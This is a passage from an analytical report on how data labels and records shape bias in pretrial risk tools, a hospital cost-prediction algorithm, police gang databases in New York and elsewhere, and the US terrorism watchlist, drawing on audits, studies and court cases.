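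The tools also differ. The New York algorithm was trained on many local cases, whereas the PSA applies a fixed set of points developed on data from several states and the federal courts. The simulations also assume that defendants the algorithm would detain stay in jail, where they can't miss court or be arrested on the street. A Dane County judge chooses between a signature bond and cash bail, and many people pay the bail and leave. If only 5 per cent of defendants respond to bail, better predictions can do little to change outcomes. The trial is therefore good evidence about giving judges the PSA, but not about what an accurate algorithm could achieve if it controlled detention.

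A trial can hide a score's effect because the same judge sees the score in some cases and not in others. The judge might apply what they learn from the scores to the cases without one, which would make the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to a tool in different ways, and examines how those responses affect a trial's estimate.

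Based on their findings in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research may have overestimated how badly judges predict. Simulations count it as an error when a judge releases a high-risk defendant, but a judge who releases a twenty-year-old may know the risk and accept it. Stevenson and Doleac expect the same reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions, where judges are legally supposed to consider only risk. This leniency doesn't excuse the judges in the mid-Atlantic city who were harsher on people with out-of-state addresses, because mercy doesn't explain that. But it means some of the improvement in the simulations would have come from jailing more young people like Andre, whose age raises his score and is also, to many judges, a reason to release him.

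## Recalculating scores with different records and labels

The trials and simulations of bail decisions took each tool's records and label as given. Researchers can test those choices by keeping the formula, changing one input or the label, and counting the people whose score or recommendation changes. Since nothing else changes, any difference must come from that change. The method needs a second record to substitute for the first, and the result is weak evidence about bias unless the second record is closer to the truth.

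### Police charges in San Francisco

When San Francisco police take someone to jail, an officer has wide freedom in choosing the charges, and almost nobody reviews the choice until prosecutors decide what to file, usually about two days later. Because the PSA report has to be ready within 24 hours so that low-risk people can go home quickly, it relies on the officer's charges. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) asked how often charges that never led to a conviction had made the recommendation stricter.

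The version that San Francisco tried out from mid-2016 to mid-2017 had four steps:

1. Staff calculated the PSA's two risk scores and its violence warning. The officer's charges could affect only the warning.
2. They checked the charges against a list of serious offences, including murder, robbery and felony domestic violence. A match meant "release not recommended", whatever the scores. So did extradition, or a violent charge together with the violence warning.
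3. For everybody else, they looked up the two scores in a grid with four levels: release with court reminders, release with phone reporting, release with close supervision, and "release not recommended".
4. They raised the result by one level for certain less serious charges, such as misdemeanour domestic violence, or if there was a violence warning but no violent charge.

Suppose police arrest a man over a stolen phone. He scores 2 for the risk of missing court and 3 for the risk of a new arrest, and has no violence warning, so the grid puts him on the lowest level. He stays there if the officer books him for theft, but if the officer thinks he used force and books him for robbery, step 2 moves him straight to "release not recommended". Say the officer books him for robbery, but months later the prosecutor drops that charge and he pleads guilty to theft. Recalculating with only the theft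 moves his recommendation from the strictest level to the most lenient, although his age, record and scores are the same.

Lum and colleagues did this for real cases. They transcribed forms that the city's public defenders had saved and matched them to court records, which gave them 1,916 assessments. To check that they had understood the tool, they wrote a program to reproduce it, which matched the original form's final recommendation 97.4 per cent of the time. They then ran the program using only the charges that had led to convictions. The results cover the 88.3 per cent of cases in which every charge had been settled.

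The automatic exclusion in step 2 applied to 29.4 per cent of defendants when scores used the officers' charges and 8.7 per cent when they used conviction charges. One-level increases fell from 23.7 to 9.1 per cent of cases, and violence warnings from 20.2 to 9.3 per cent. Overall, 27.4 per cent of defendants received a stricter recommendation than their convictions alone would have produced.

| Effect of charges that did not lead to a conviction | Black defendants | Other defendants |
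|---|---|---|
| Automatic exclusion | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| One-level increase | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Violence warning | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Stricter final recommendation | 27.2% | 27.5% |

Unsupported exclusions affected Black defendants more often, yet final recommendations rose equally often in both groups, because more Black defendants were already on one of the top two levels before anybody considered the charges. A robbery charge can't raise the recommendation of a man whose scores already put him on the top level. If police book a man on the second-highest level for felony domestic violence and a court convicts him of the misdemeanour, his recommendation is the same under either charge, because the felony takes him to the top level through step 2 and the misdemeanour takes him there through step 4.

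The equal figures in the last row are therefore poor evidence that the process treated the two groups alike. Lum and colleagues warn that relaxing a county's grid to release more people could create a racial gap in the effect of charges where none had been visible. Judges may also have reacted to the exclusions and warnings, which the form showed separately from the final recommendation.

The gap in unsupported exclusions doesn't by itself prove that officers were biased. With the officers' charges, the tool excluded 33.9 per cent of Black defendants and 25.9 per cent of others, and about 70 per cent of the exclusions in each group disappeared on recalculation. If officers had been booking Black people for serious offences on much weaker evidence, a larger share of Black defendants' exclusions should have disappeared, unless prosecutors and courts were also more willing to convict them. Most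 of the gap exists because Black defendants faced such charges more often. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether the two groups' conduct differed, although an earlier study of the city's public defender cases identified booking charges as one of the largest sources of racial disparity in its justice system.

### Conviction as a benchmark

A conviction is an imperfect measure of what somebody did, and it can be wrong in either direction. A guilty person may be acquitted because the evidence falls just short. Prosecutors also settle several cases in one deal, and Lum and colleagues counted only convictions on charges from the arrest that prompted the assessment. Both problems make the officers' charges look less justified than they were. When Lum and colleagues removed people who had pleaded guilty only to charges from other cases, the effects were smaller but the pattern was the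 same.

On the other hand, plea bargaining often starts from the officer's charges, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. An inflated charge can therefore help produce the conviction that seems to justify it. If that happens, 27.4 per cent is too low.

The sample was also limited to public defenders' clients in one city. One of the three researchers worked in the public defender's office, and the other two worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which criticises pretrial tools in *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*. These affiliations don't affect the arithmetic, but readers need not accept the researchers' description of every charge without a conviction as "unfair". The researchers changed only the current charges and left past convictions and missed court dates as recorded, so the study can't show how much bias those records contain.

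Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the PSA, later revised it. The exclusions and increases that used to be automatic are now examples of optional guidance, and the new grid doesn't recommend detention. But counties did not have to adopt the revision, and San Francisco was still using the old version when the study appeared in January 2020.

The revision supports the argument that people can inspect and correct a procedure, at least when the problem is a written rule. The officer's choice of charge is harder to correct. Like the prosecutors in the sentencing studies, a booking officer who knows the exclusion list could choose a charge for its effect, in this case to keep somebody in jail. Lum and colleagues did not look at individual officers, so they have no evidence that any officer did this. They suggest monitoring the ratio of more serious to less serious versions of similar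 charges, over time and by group.

### How well arrests measure offending

Researchers could recalculate risk scores using convictions instead of booking charges because court files contain both. No file lists the crimes people actually committed, so they can't recalculate the scores using offending instead of arrests. The best available check is to compare arrests with other evidence about who offends.

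For drug and traffic offences, that evidence shows large differences. Besides the marijuana figures that Mayson cites, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. Another team measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much drivers there sped. People don't usually report these offences to the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers go.

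Violent crime is different because a victim can often report it and describe the offender. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, used police records from 16 American states to calculate how often violent incidents led to an arrest. The records covered about 3.5 million incidents between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white.

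| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gap is small for murder and rape and large for robbery and assault. In every row, police were more likely to arrest white offenders. Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but half of Tennessee incidents with a Black offender happened in Memphis, compared with 5 per cent of those with a white offender.

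Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lower arrest rate for Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and residents who distrust the police after years of heavy-handed treatment may be less willing to help them. Under either explanation, the lower rate is compatible with unfair treatment of Black neighbourhoods.

Their attempt to isolate the effect of race with statistical controls did not give a stable answer. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. They also cite a study of crimes that Black and white people committed together, in which the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Because that study compares people involved in the same incident, it is a good reason not to read the table as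 proof that police favour Black offenders.

Surveys of crime victims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. The racial make-up of the violent offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest for violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's claim that only arrest data are reliable is true of many offences, but for violent crime, victims' descriptions are also evidence. Even if the figures match nationally, there can be large errors in particular places, as Memphis and Nashville show.

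A tool's developers therefore face different errors depending on the label they choose. Arrests for any offence include many drug arrests, which overstate Black people's offending relative to white people's. Arrests for violence largely avoid that problem, but they would lead a tool to underestimate reoffending in cities like Memphis. Trying to correct for racial bias using arrest data alone could then make the error worse.

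Using arrest as the label also affects offenders' scores differently depending on the type of violence. Across the 16 states, about 63 per cent of recorded aggravated assaults and 29 per cent of recorded rapes led to an arrest. Suppose two men each have a 20 per cent chance of committing another crime that comes to police attention, one an assault and the other a rape. Their chances of rearrest are about 13 and 6 per cent, so a tool that predicts arrest will rate the second man less than half as risky as the first.

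These figures also have limits. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police, and the records count most Hispanic people as white. The records also lack identifiers for offenders, so researchers can't follow one person from crime to crime to build a better label. Still, the evidence helps interpret the comparison of judges and the pretrial tool in the mid-Atlantic city. The tool beat more judges when the outcome was a new arrest for violence than it did with any other outcome, and those arrests are the least likely to exaggerate Black people's offending.

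### Health spending as a measure of need

The clearest test of a label comes from medicine, where researchers had both the label and better measures of what it was supposed to represent. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the health-care program that used spending to measure sickness, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of predicted costs for extra help from nurses and doctors, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

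The program was fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because it was harder for them to get care. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so the result does not depend only on diagnosis counts.

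The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They used illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, which no hospital could have known in advance. The figure is therefore a better guide to the size of the problem than to what a new label would achieve.

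They trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label, and then looked at the top 3 per cent of patients under each model.

| Label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
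| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. Developers could have defended any of the three labels as reasonable, and the models' ability to predict each outcome varied much less than the racial make-up of the groups they selected.

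Doctors had a chance to correct the scores when they decided whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked people at random from those with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. The doctors' decisions therefore corrected little of the bias caused by the label, perhaps because nobody had told them that the score measured cost.

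The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

On the day the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was the program studied. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, which is why the program was biased as a measure of need.

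Later researchers have reanalyzed the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that leaving out some inputs helped, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the least biased label from a sample of only 1,024 patients. Because these reanalyses start from the same hospital's patients, they don't independently confirm the original result, and the manufacturer's test is the stronger replication.

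*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reports that spending failed to flag 38 per cent of the sicker patients overall, but only 13 per cent of those already in the programme. It also wrongly flagged 64 per cent of the less sick patients in the programme, compared with 37 per cent overall. This is probably because patients under closer supervision receive more care and so cost more, although only 452 patients were enrolled and they may have differed in other ways. The original finding probably stands, because Obermeyer and colleagues checked and found that the programme did not affect Black and white patients differently. But a hospital that retrained the model on later spending would partly be predicting whom it had already chosen to help. A pretrial tool could develop a similar fault if defendants under close supervision were more likely to be caught for the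 same conduct.

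## Inspections of gang databases and terrorism watchlists

Researchers could check booking charges against convictions, but nobody keeps a separate record of gang membership to check the databases against. Courts rarely rule on whether a listed person belongs to a gang, so official inspectors have mostly checked whether police followed their own rules when they entered, kept and removed names. New York has had two such inspections, published in 2023 and 2025.

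### What gets a person listed

The New York Police Department (NYPD) has kept its Criminal Group Database since 2013. An officer nominates someone in writing, the officer's supervisor signs the nomination, and a unit that analyses social media gives final approval.

The NYPD narrowed the grounds for adding people to its gang database in October 2023. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), by Cogan, the federal judge hearing a lawsuit against the city, describes the old grounds, and the NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026) lists the current ones. Texas has a statewide database with different rules, which the Texas State Auditor's Office describes in *Follow-up Audit on the Department of Public Safety's Texas Gang Intelligence Database* (2025).

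| Ground for listing somebody | New York until October 2023 | New York now | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission in court, or a court's finding | No separate ground | No separate ground | Enough |
| Admission outside court | Enough, including on social media | Enough, including on social media | Needs another ground |
| Identification by other people | Enough with two sources | Enough with two sources | Needs another ground |
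| Tattoos, colours or hand signs | Needed another ground | No separate ground | Needs another ground |
| Gang locations and associates | Enough together | No separate ground | Needs another ground |

Even a person's own admission of gang membership can depend on an officer's judgment. The old New York rules let officers treat language, symbols, pictures or colours in a post as an admission. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit say that "Happy birthday gang" would have been enough. The current rule still accepts an admission on the person's own social media account, so an officer has to decide which posts are admissions and which are just slang or posing. In Texas, an admission made outside court meets only half of the requirements for an entry.

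In New York, both of the sources who name someone as a gang member can be police officers, so this ground for inclusion may amount to the opinions of two colleagues, without outside corroboration. Officers must also have a "reasonable belief" that the person is a member, but the old rules did not specify how much evidence that required.

Criteria based on places and associates depend on earlier decisions about which places are gang locations and which people are gang members. Under the old rules, a teenager could be added to the database for living in a housing project that police had marked as a gang location and spending time with listed neighbours. Police dropped this criterion in 2023 but, according to the plaintiffs, did not remove the people already listed under it.

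Officers also decide which groups count. At a city council hearing in 2025, police officials said they did not enter Italian American mobsters because the database was for street gangs (Amsterdam News, 2025). The plaintiffs say that police also leave out the Proud Boys and the Russian and Albanian criminal organisations. An officer can also choose not to fill in the form for someone who fits the criteria, and police have acknowledged that they do not enter everyone who does, even within the groups they cover.

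### What the inspectors found in New York

The New York City Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption agency, checked the files of a sample of 531 people (*DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response*, 2025). Police had added 148 of them since the rules changed in October 2023. The other 383 had been due for a review between 2020 and 2024.

Of the 148 new entries, 97 were based on social media posts alone, 31 on two sources, 13 on an admission to an officer, and 7 on both posts and sources. The inspectors found the files more detailed than those they had seen for the 2023 report, when officers often wrote little more than a request to list somebody. But the pictures of posts embedded in the forms were too small to see clearly, so the inspectors couldn't properly assess the posts and relied on the officers' descriptions. For about two-thirds of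 the new entries, then, nobody outside the police checked whether the post was an admission.

The 31 entries that relied on sources were worse. Six officers wrote all of them, and three of those officers wrote 19 of them in language that looked copied and pasted. A typical explanation was that a colleague knew through his work that the person was a gang member. One officer used the same passage at least six times and once left in the wrong person's name. In four of the 31 entries, the nominating officer was also one of the two supposedly independent sources.

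Those four cases involved few officers, and the written rules didn't clearly forbid the practice. The copied explanations matter more, because a supervisor who reads that a colleague "has knowledge" of somebody's membership has nothing to evaluate. Officers had obtained the required signatures on all but one of the 148 entries, so the approvals did not prevent either problem. In February 2026 police changed the policy to stop counting the nominating officer as a source and to require "substantive explanations" of why officers believe somebody is a member.

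Eighty of the new entries were for children under 18. Police were supposed to tell a parent or guardian within 60 days unless doing so could compromise an investigation. They cited an active investigation in 53 cases. They could not produce the required record of notification for any of the others, although three files contained notes that somebody had told the parents. The current policy makes the nominating officer responsible for telling the parent or guardian and requires quarterly audits.

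### Staying on the list

Police must review each entry on the list every two years if they entered the person as a minor and every three years otherwise. Until October 2023 the policy required only that the person's "actions and records" justify keeping the entry. In the inspectors' sample, officers reviewed 232 entries under that rule and renewed 195. The reasons they gave were an arrest (117 cases), contact with police in the previous three years (29), an active social media account (21), custody (18), and parole or probation (10).

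About a quarter of these renewals, 50 out of 195, therefore rested on contact with police or on using social media. The plaintiffs say that officers stop listed people more often, so being listed could have led to the contact that kept people on the list. Under the new rule, police must remove people unless officers have arrested them for violence, a weapon or a crime that furthered the gang's activities, or they are in custody or on parole or probation. After the change, officers reviewed 146 entries and renewed 86, or 59 per cent, down from 84 per cent. An arrest for one of these crimes is still enough to keep someone on the list, and an officer still decides whether a crime furthered a gang's activities.

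The inspectors found that one person decided each renewal and signed the form twice, as reporting officer and as reviewing supervisor. None of the renewal forms had documents attached to prove the arrest, custody, parole or probation. Four renewals relied on arrests whose records had been sealed, although police had not yet banned this.

The most serious failures were in the software that scheduled the reviews. If police entered someone aged 16 or 17 who turned 18 before the two-year review, the program postponed the review by a year. Of 59 sampled entries for people listed as minors, officers reviewed one on time and 48 over six months late. Staff shortages also contributed to delays across the database.

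In September 2025, after the inspectors asked for missing forms, police discovered another 3,846 entries that the system had never queued for review. They removed 3,478 of them and renewed 368. In October they reported another coding error that had affected the review dates of 1,959 people.

The database's supplier could correct these errors once they were found, as advocates of automation would expect, but nobody noticed them until outsiders asked for the files. In 2023 police had also rejected two recommendations that would have limited the damage. One was to review everyone on the list immediately, and the other was to make entries inaccessible when their review was 60 days overdue.

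### Why the list shrank

The database held 16,141 people in December 2022, 13,989 in June 2024 and 8,563 in October 2025. Clearing the forgotten entries accounts for 3,478 (64 per cent) of the 5,426-person drop after June 2024.

Police also seem to be adding far fewer people. By the plaintiffs' figures, police added 17,452 between January 2014 and February 2018, about 350 a month. The inspectors' sample included all 68 adults added in roughly the first six months of the new rules and all 80 minors added in roughly the first nine, or about 20 people a month. Jocelyn Strauber, who heads the Department of Investigation, told Amsterdam News that timely reviews and stricter entry rules could both have reduced the list, but that nobody could be sure how much her office's recommendations had contributed.

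The people on the list were still mainly Black and Hispanic men aged 18 to 34. In June 2024, 70.5 per cent were Black and 28.2 per cent Hispanic. According to the plaintiffs, the two groups made up 98.58 per cent of active entries in February 2025.

Critics take this as evidence that the reforms changed nothing. Anthony Posada, a lawyer who campaigns for abolition, told Amsterdam News that police were still "specifically cataloging Black and Brown people". But removals could hardly have changed the percentages, because in June 2024 only 180 of the 13,989 people on the list were neither Black nor Hispanic. Even if police had kept all 180 and removed only Black and Hispanic people, the list of 8,563 would still be 97.9 per cent Black or Hispanic.

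The unchanged make-up is therefore almost no evidence of whether the removals were fair. The reform still benefited the thousands of Black and Hispanic people it removed from a list that had kept them past their review dates. To find out whether the new entry rules reduced bias, an auditor would need to know the race of the people added since October 2023 and of those whom police considered but did not add.

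### Inspections elsewhere

Other inspectors found similar faults under different rules. In *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), the California State Auditor examined CalGang, a shared database of more than 150,000 people. The auditors checked 100 people's records at four agencies and found that 13 should not have been listed on the evidence available. Of the 563 grounds recorded for listing these 100 people, 131 (23 per cent) lacked adequate support. The database also showed 42 people as under one year old when they were entered, 28 of them listed for "admitting" to being gang members. Most of these were presumably mistyped dates, but nobody had noticed them.

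In Texas, auditors tested how long police kept entries in the state's gang database, but not whether the entries were true. Of 65,832 records in November 2024, 7,199 had gone more than five years without the validation that federal regulations require, and 1,579 of those had gone more than ten. Nine in ten of the overdue records were for people sentenced to prison. Those records went overdue because the state paused their expiry dates and agencies could ignore the reminders. One record was set to expire in 3003. Texas law allows police to list children as young as 10, and people they have never arrested.

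Chicago police kept gang information in several separate systems rather than a single database. In *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections*, the Chicago Office of Inspector General counted 134,242 people whom officers had labelled as gang members on arrest cards over 20 years. Black and Latino males made up 91.3 per cent of them, and 13 of the city's 77 community areas accounted for over half the cards. The police accepted the findings and promised a new system, but planned to keep all the old data. An oversight board shut down a Chicago police gang database in 2023, according to Amsterdam News.

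The Gangs Violence Matrix, a list London's police created in 2012, gave each person a "harm score" based on intelligence and records of violence, then sorted people into red, amber and green. Amnesty International reported in *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) that 3,806 people were on the list in October 2017 and that 78 per cent of them were Black. About 40 per cent had a harm score of zero.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law, issued an enforcement notice against the police in November 2018. It found that the matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, that some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from it, and that police shared the data too widely. In 2022, facing a legal challenge, the police accepted that they had operated the matrix unlawfully and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people in the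 lowest risk category. They closed it in February 2024 and replaced it with another violence assessment tool.

The London formula gave people with no recorded violence a score of zero, but they stayed on the list. Any bias can't have come from the scoring alone, because being listed was enough to subject people to police attention.

### Do the lists mirror who is involved in violence?

Police often respond to complaints about racial disparity by saying their lists reflect who commits and suffers gang violence. The argument has some force in New York, where well over 90 per cent of both victims and suspects in shootings have been Black or Hispanic, according to the NYPD's annual enforcement reports. If the list is meant to prevent shootings, comparing it with the city's population, about half of which is Black or Hispanic, is a poor test of bias.

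The argument was weaker in London, where Amnesty cited police figures showing that Black people were responsible for 27 per cent of serious youth violence but made up 78 per cent of the matrix. The two figures need not match exactly, because youth violence includes offences unrelated to gangs. However, a 2018 review for the Mayor of London also concluded that young Black men were over-represented relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims.

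Even if a list had exactly the same racial make-up as the people it is meant to identify, that would not show that it names the right individuals. Suppose 1,000 people in a city take part in shootings, and 96 per cent of them are Black or Hispanic. Police could pick 1,000 young men at random from the same neighbourhoods and get a list with much the same racial make-up that included almost none of the people involved.

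A better test would compare people who were on the list at some past date with unlisted people of the same age, neighbourhood and criminal record. If the list identifies people involved in violence, the listed group should later have been involved in many more shootings. Gunshot injuries would be a better measure than arrests, since hospitals treat the wounded whether or not police were watching them. If listed Black men were later involved in shootings less often than listed white men, that would suggest police had set a lower bar for listing Black men. The New York list has so few white people, though, that this comparison would be imprecise.

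An auditor could also take people convicted of organised violence and check how many in each racial group the police had listed beforehand, which would show who was missing. Independent reviewers could test officers' readings of posts directly by reading a sample of files without names, photographs or addresses and deciding whether each person met the criteria.

The cleared backlog is a partial test of whether entries were still useful. Of the 3,846 forgotten entries, 90 per cent were for people who met none of the conditions for staying on the list. These people may have left their gangs, avoided arrest or never belonged to a gang. The backlog was also unusual, since officers removed only 41 per cent of the sampled entries they reviewed after October 2023. Still, a list that included several thousand people with no recent qualifying arrest was probably not an accurate picture of current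 violence.

Police have offered little evidence that the list reduces crime. The police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, told the city council that it helps identify likely targets of retaliation after a shooting, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Defense of NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2025). This use is plausible, and it doesn't require proof that everyone listed is a criminal, because identifying likely victims is also useful. But when council members asked in 2025 for data on the list's effect on crime, officials had none. In 2023, police accepted a recommendation to publish a statement of how the database contributes to public safety, but they had not done so by October 2025.

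Tisch announced in January 2026 that 2025 had the fewest shootings on record (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026). A police spokesperson had earlier credited tools such as the database for the decline. The database shrank during the same period, but most of the known removals came late in the year and other things affect the number of shootings, so the figures can't establish whether a large database helps prevent them.

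### Where an entry goes

Under NYPD policy, an entry is only an investigative lead, and officers may not stop or arrest somebody because of it. Only selected staff can open the database, but any officer who looks up a name in the department's main search system, the Domain Awareness System, sees whether the person is listed and with which gang. The plaintiffs say the department trains officers to look up everybody they stop or arrest. The entry can therefore affect what an officer does after the stop, such as how long to hold somebody or what to ask.

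The three plaintiffs, all Black men, say they have never belonged to a gang. One says that officers arrested him for jaywalking in 2023 and held him for about five hours while gang detectives questioned him about other matters. Another says he learned that police had labelled him a gang member when a relative saw his picture on a bulletin board outside a police station. The third believes police listed him after somebody falsely accused him of attempted murder. He spent two years in jail awaiting trial before he was acquitted. Amsterdam News reports the opposite order, in which the listing led to the accusation and therefore to his two years in jail.

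The 2023 inspectors reported no evidence that being listed had in itself caused harm, but recognised that it could. Critics point to accounts like these and object that police get the benefit of the doubt while the people affected have to produce data, as Antonio Reynoso, the Brooklyn borough president, told Amsterdam News. Police files record why somebody is on the list but not why a later stop lasted five hours. Cogan observed that people could be suffering such harm without knowing the cause. The NYPD could test whether being listed leads to longer stops by comparing how long officers held listed and unlisted people stopped for the same minor offence.

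The plaintiffs also argue that the list replaced another discriminatory practice. After a court ruled against New York's stop-and-frisk programme in 2013, recorded stops fell by 74.6 per cent. The plaintiffs say the number of people entered as active gang members rose by a similar proportion over roughly the same period. If the two changes are connected, discretion moved from the street to the list. But the only evidence for a connection is timing, and the list's total size complicates it. Even if new entries rose, the list was about half as large in 2018 as at its launch in 2013.

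In December 2025 Cogan allowed the case against the city to continue. He dismissed the claims against three police officials as redundant and declined, pending more evidence, to let the plaintiffs represent everyone on the list. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the database is discriminatory. Cogan also refused to let the plaintiffs stay anonymous, and Devone Rice, Tyzjay Davis and Quamari McAllister have since given their names in a *First Amended Class Action Complaint*.

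Abolition has support in the city council but has not become law. An earlier bill would have required police, before destroying the records, to notify people on the list and explain how to request their own, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Proposed legislation to abolish the Criminal Group Database* (2025). The new version, the New York City Council's *Introduction 460* (2026), was introduced in January 2026. It then had 26 of the 51 council members as sponsors and was with the public safety committee. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, promised during his campaign to delete the database but has since moved closer to Tisch's position, according to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group.

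The NYPD can also share entries with prosecutors when relevant to a case, with other law enforcement agencies, and even with community leaders or the news media to address "a community concern". The policy forbids sharing them for immigration enforcement, but the plaintiffs say that police share gang labels with the FBI and the federal immigration agency, ICE. Both could be true, because the policy lets police confirm a listing during joint gang investigations and has no rule about what a partner agency may do with the information afterwards. Chicago had even fewer controls. Its police shared gang data with more than 500 agencies, including immigration authorities, without formal agreements, and people they had labelled as gang members lost the protection of the city's ordinance limiting cooperation with immigration enforcement.

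The best-known example of an entry's effects began in March 2019, when county police in Maryland stopped Kilmar Abrego Garcia outside a hardware store. An officer spent a few minutes filling in a gang interview form, citing his Chicago Bulls cap, his hooded sweatshirt and an informant who said he belonged to the gang MS-13. An immigration judge relied on the allegation when denying him bond. Another judge later barred the government from deporting him to El Salvador, but it did so in March 2025 and admitted in court that this was an administrative error. Officials still cited the gang allegation to defend his removal, six years after the officer filled in the form. He had no criminal conviction when they deported him, and the people who acted on the form had no way to question the informant.

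On the same day, the US government deported more than 130 Venezuelans whom it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Lawyers challenging the deportations filed a copy of the scoring guide that immigration officers used. It gave four points for tattoos that indicated membership and four for clothing or symbols, and eight points were enough to classify someone as a member. If all the points came from symbols and associations, officers were supposed to consult a supervisor and a lawyer first. The guide standardized how officers added up the points, but the result still depended on an officer's decision about what a tattoo meant.

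### The terrorism watchlist

The US government designated Tren de Aragua and MS-13 as foreign terrorist organisations in February 2025, so accusing someone of belonging to either gang now also means accusing them of belonging to a terrorist group. Texas had already added members of foreign terrorist organisations to its gang database in 2023.

The federal terrorism watchlist is larger and more secret than any gang database. Government agencies nominate people for it. The National Counterterrorism Center handles nominations connected with international terrorism, the FBI handles domestic ones, and a screening centre run by the FBI decides whether to accept them. Airport screeners, border officers, visa officials and local police use the list. In 2017 it contained about 1.2 million people, including about 4,600 US citizens and permanent residents. A smaller part, the No Fly List, bars people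 from boarding aircraft.

A nomination needs "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than the probable cause police need for an arrest. The government's *Watchlisting Guidance* (2013), which the news site The Intercept published in 2014, says that "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts are not necessary". It also tells officials not to automatically dismiss information because it comes from a single source or a social media post. In 2013 agencies made 468,749 nominations, and the centre rejected about 1 per cent of them. The low rate could mean that agencies nominate carefully or that the centre rarely questions their nominations.

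In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 watchlist records that the Terrorist Screening Center had already checked for quality, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent. A second report, in 2009, found that in 15 per cent of the terrorism investigations sampled, the FBI had failed to nominate people whom its own policy required it to list. In 72 per cent of the closed cases sampled, it had been late in removing people.

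An error in a watchlist nomination can bind everyone who acts on the list. In January 2005, police handcuffed and detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, when she tried to board a flight in San Francisco. The airline staff and police had followed the list correctly, but an FBI agent had misread the nomination form and ticked the boxes for the lists he meant to leave her off. The government resisted her lawsuit for eight years before a judge ruled in her favour in 2014.

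Travellers who think they are on the terrorism watchlist can apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which usually will not confirm or deny it. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this process was unconstitutional for Americans on the No Fly List. The government then began telling citizens and permanent residents whether they were on it and, in some cases, giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court upheld the revised process in 2019.

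Courts have given less protection to people on the wider list, who can usually fly but face long searches and questioning. A federal judge in Virginia ruled in 2019 that these people had no adequate way to challenge their listing, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021. In 2024, the Supreme Court allowed Yonas Fikre, an American whom the government had removed from the No Fly List, to continue his lawsuit. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, but the Court held that this did not rule out relisting him for the same kind of conduct.

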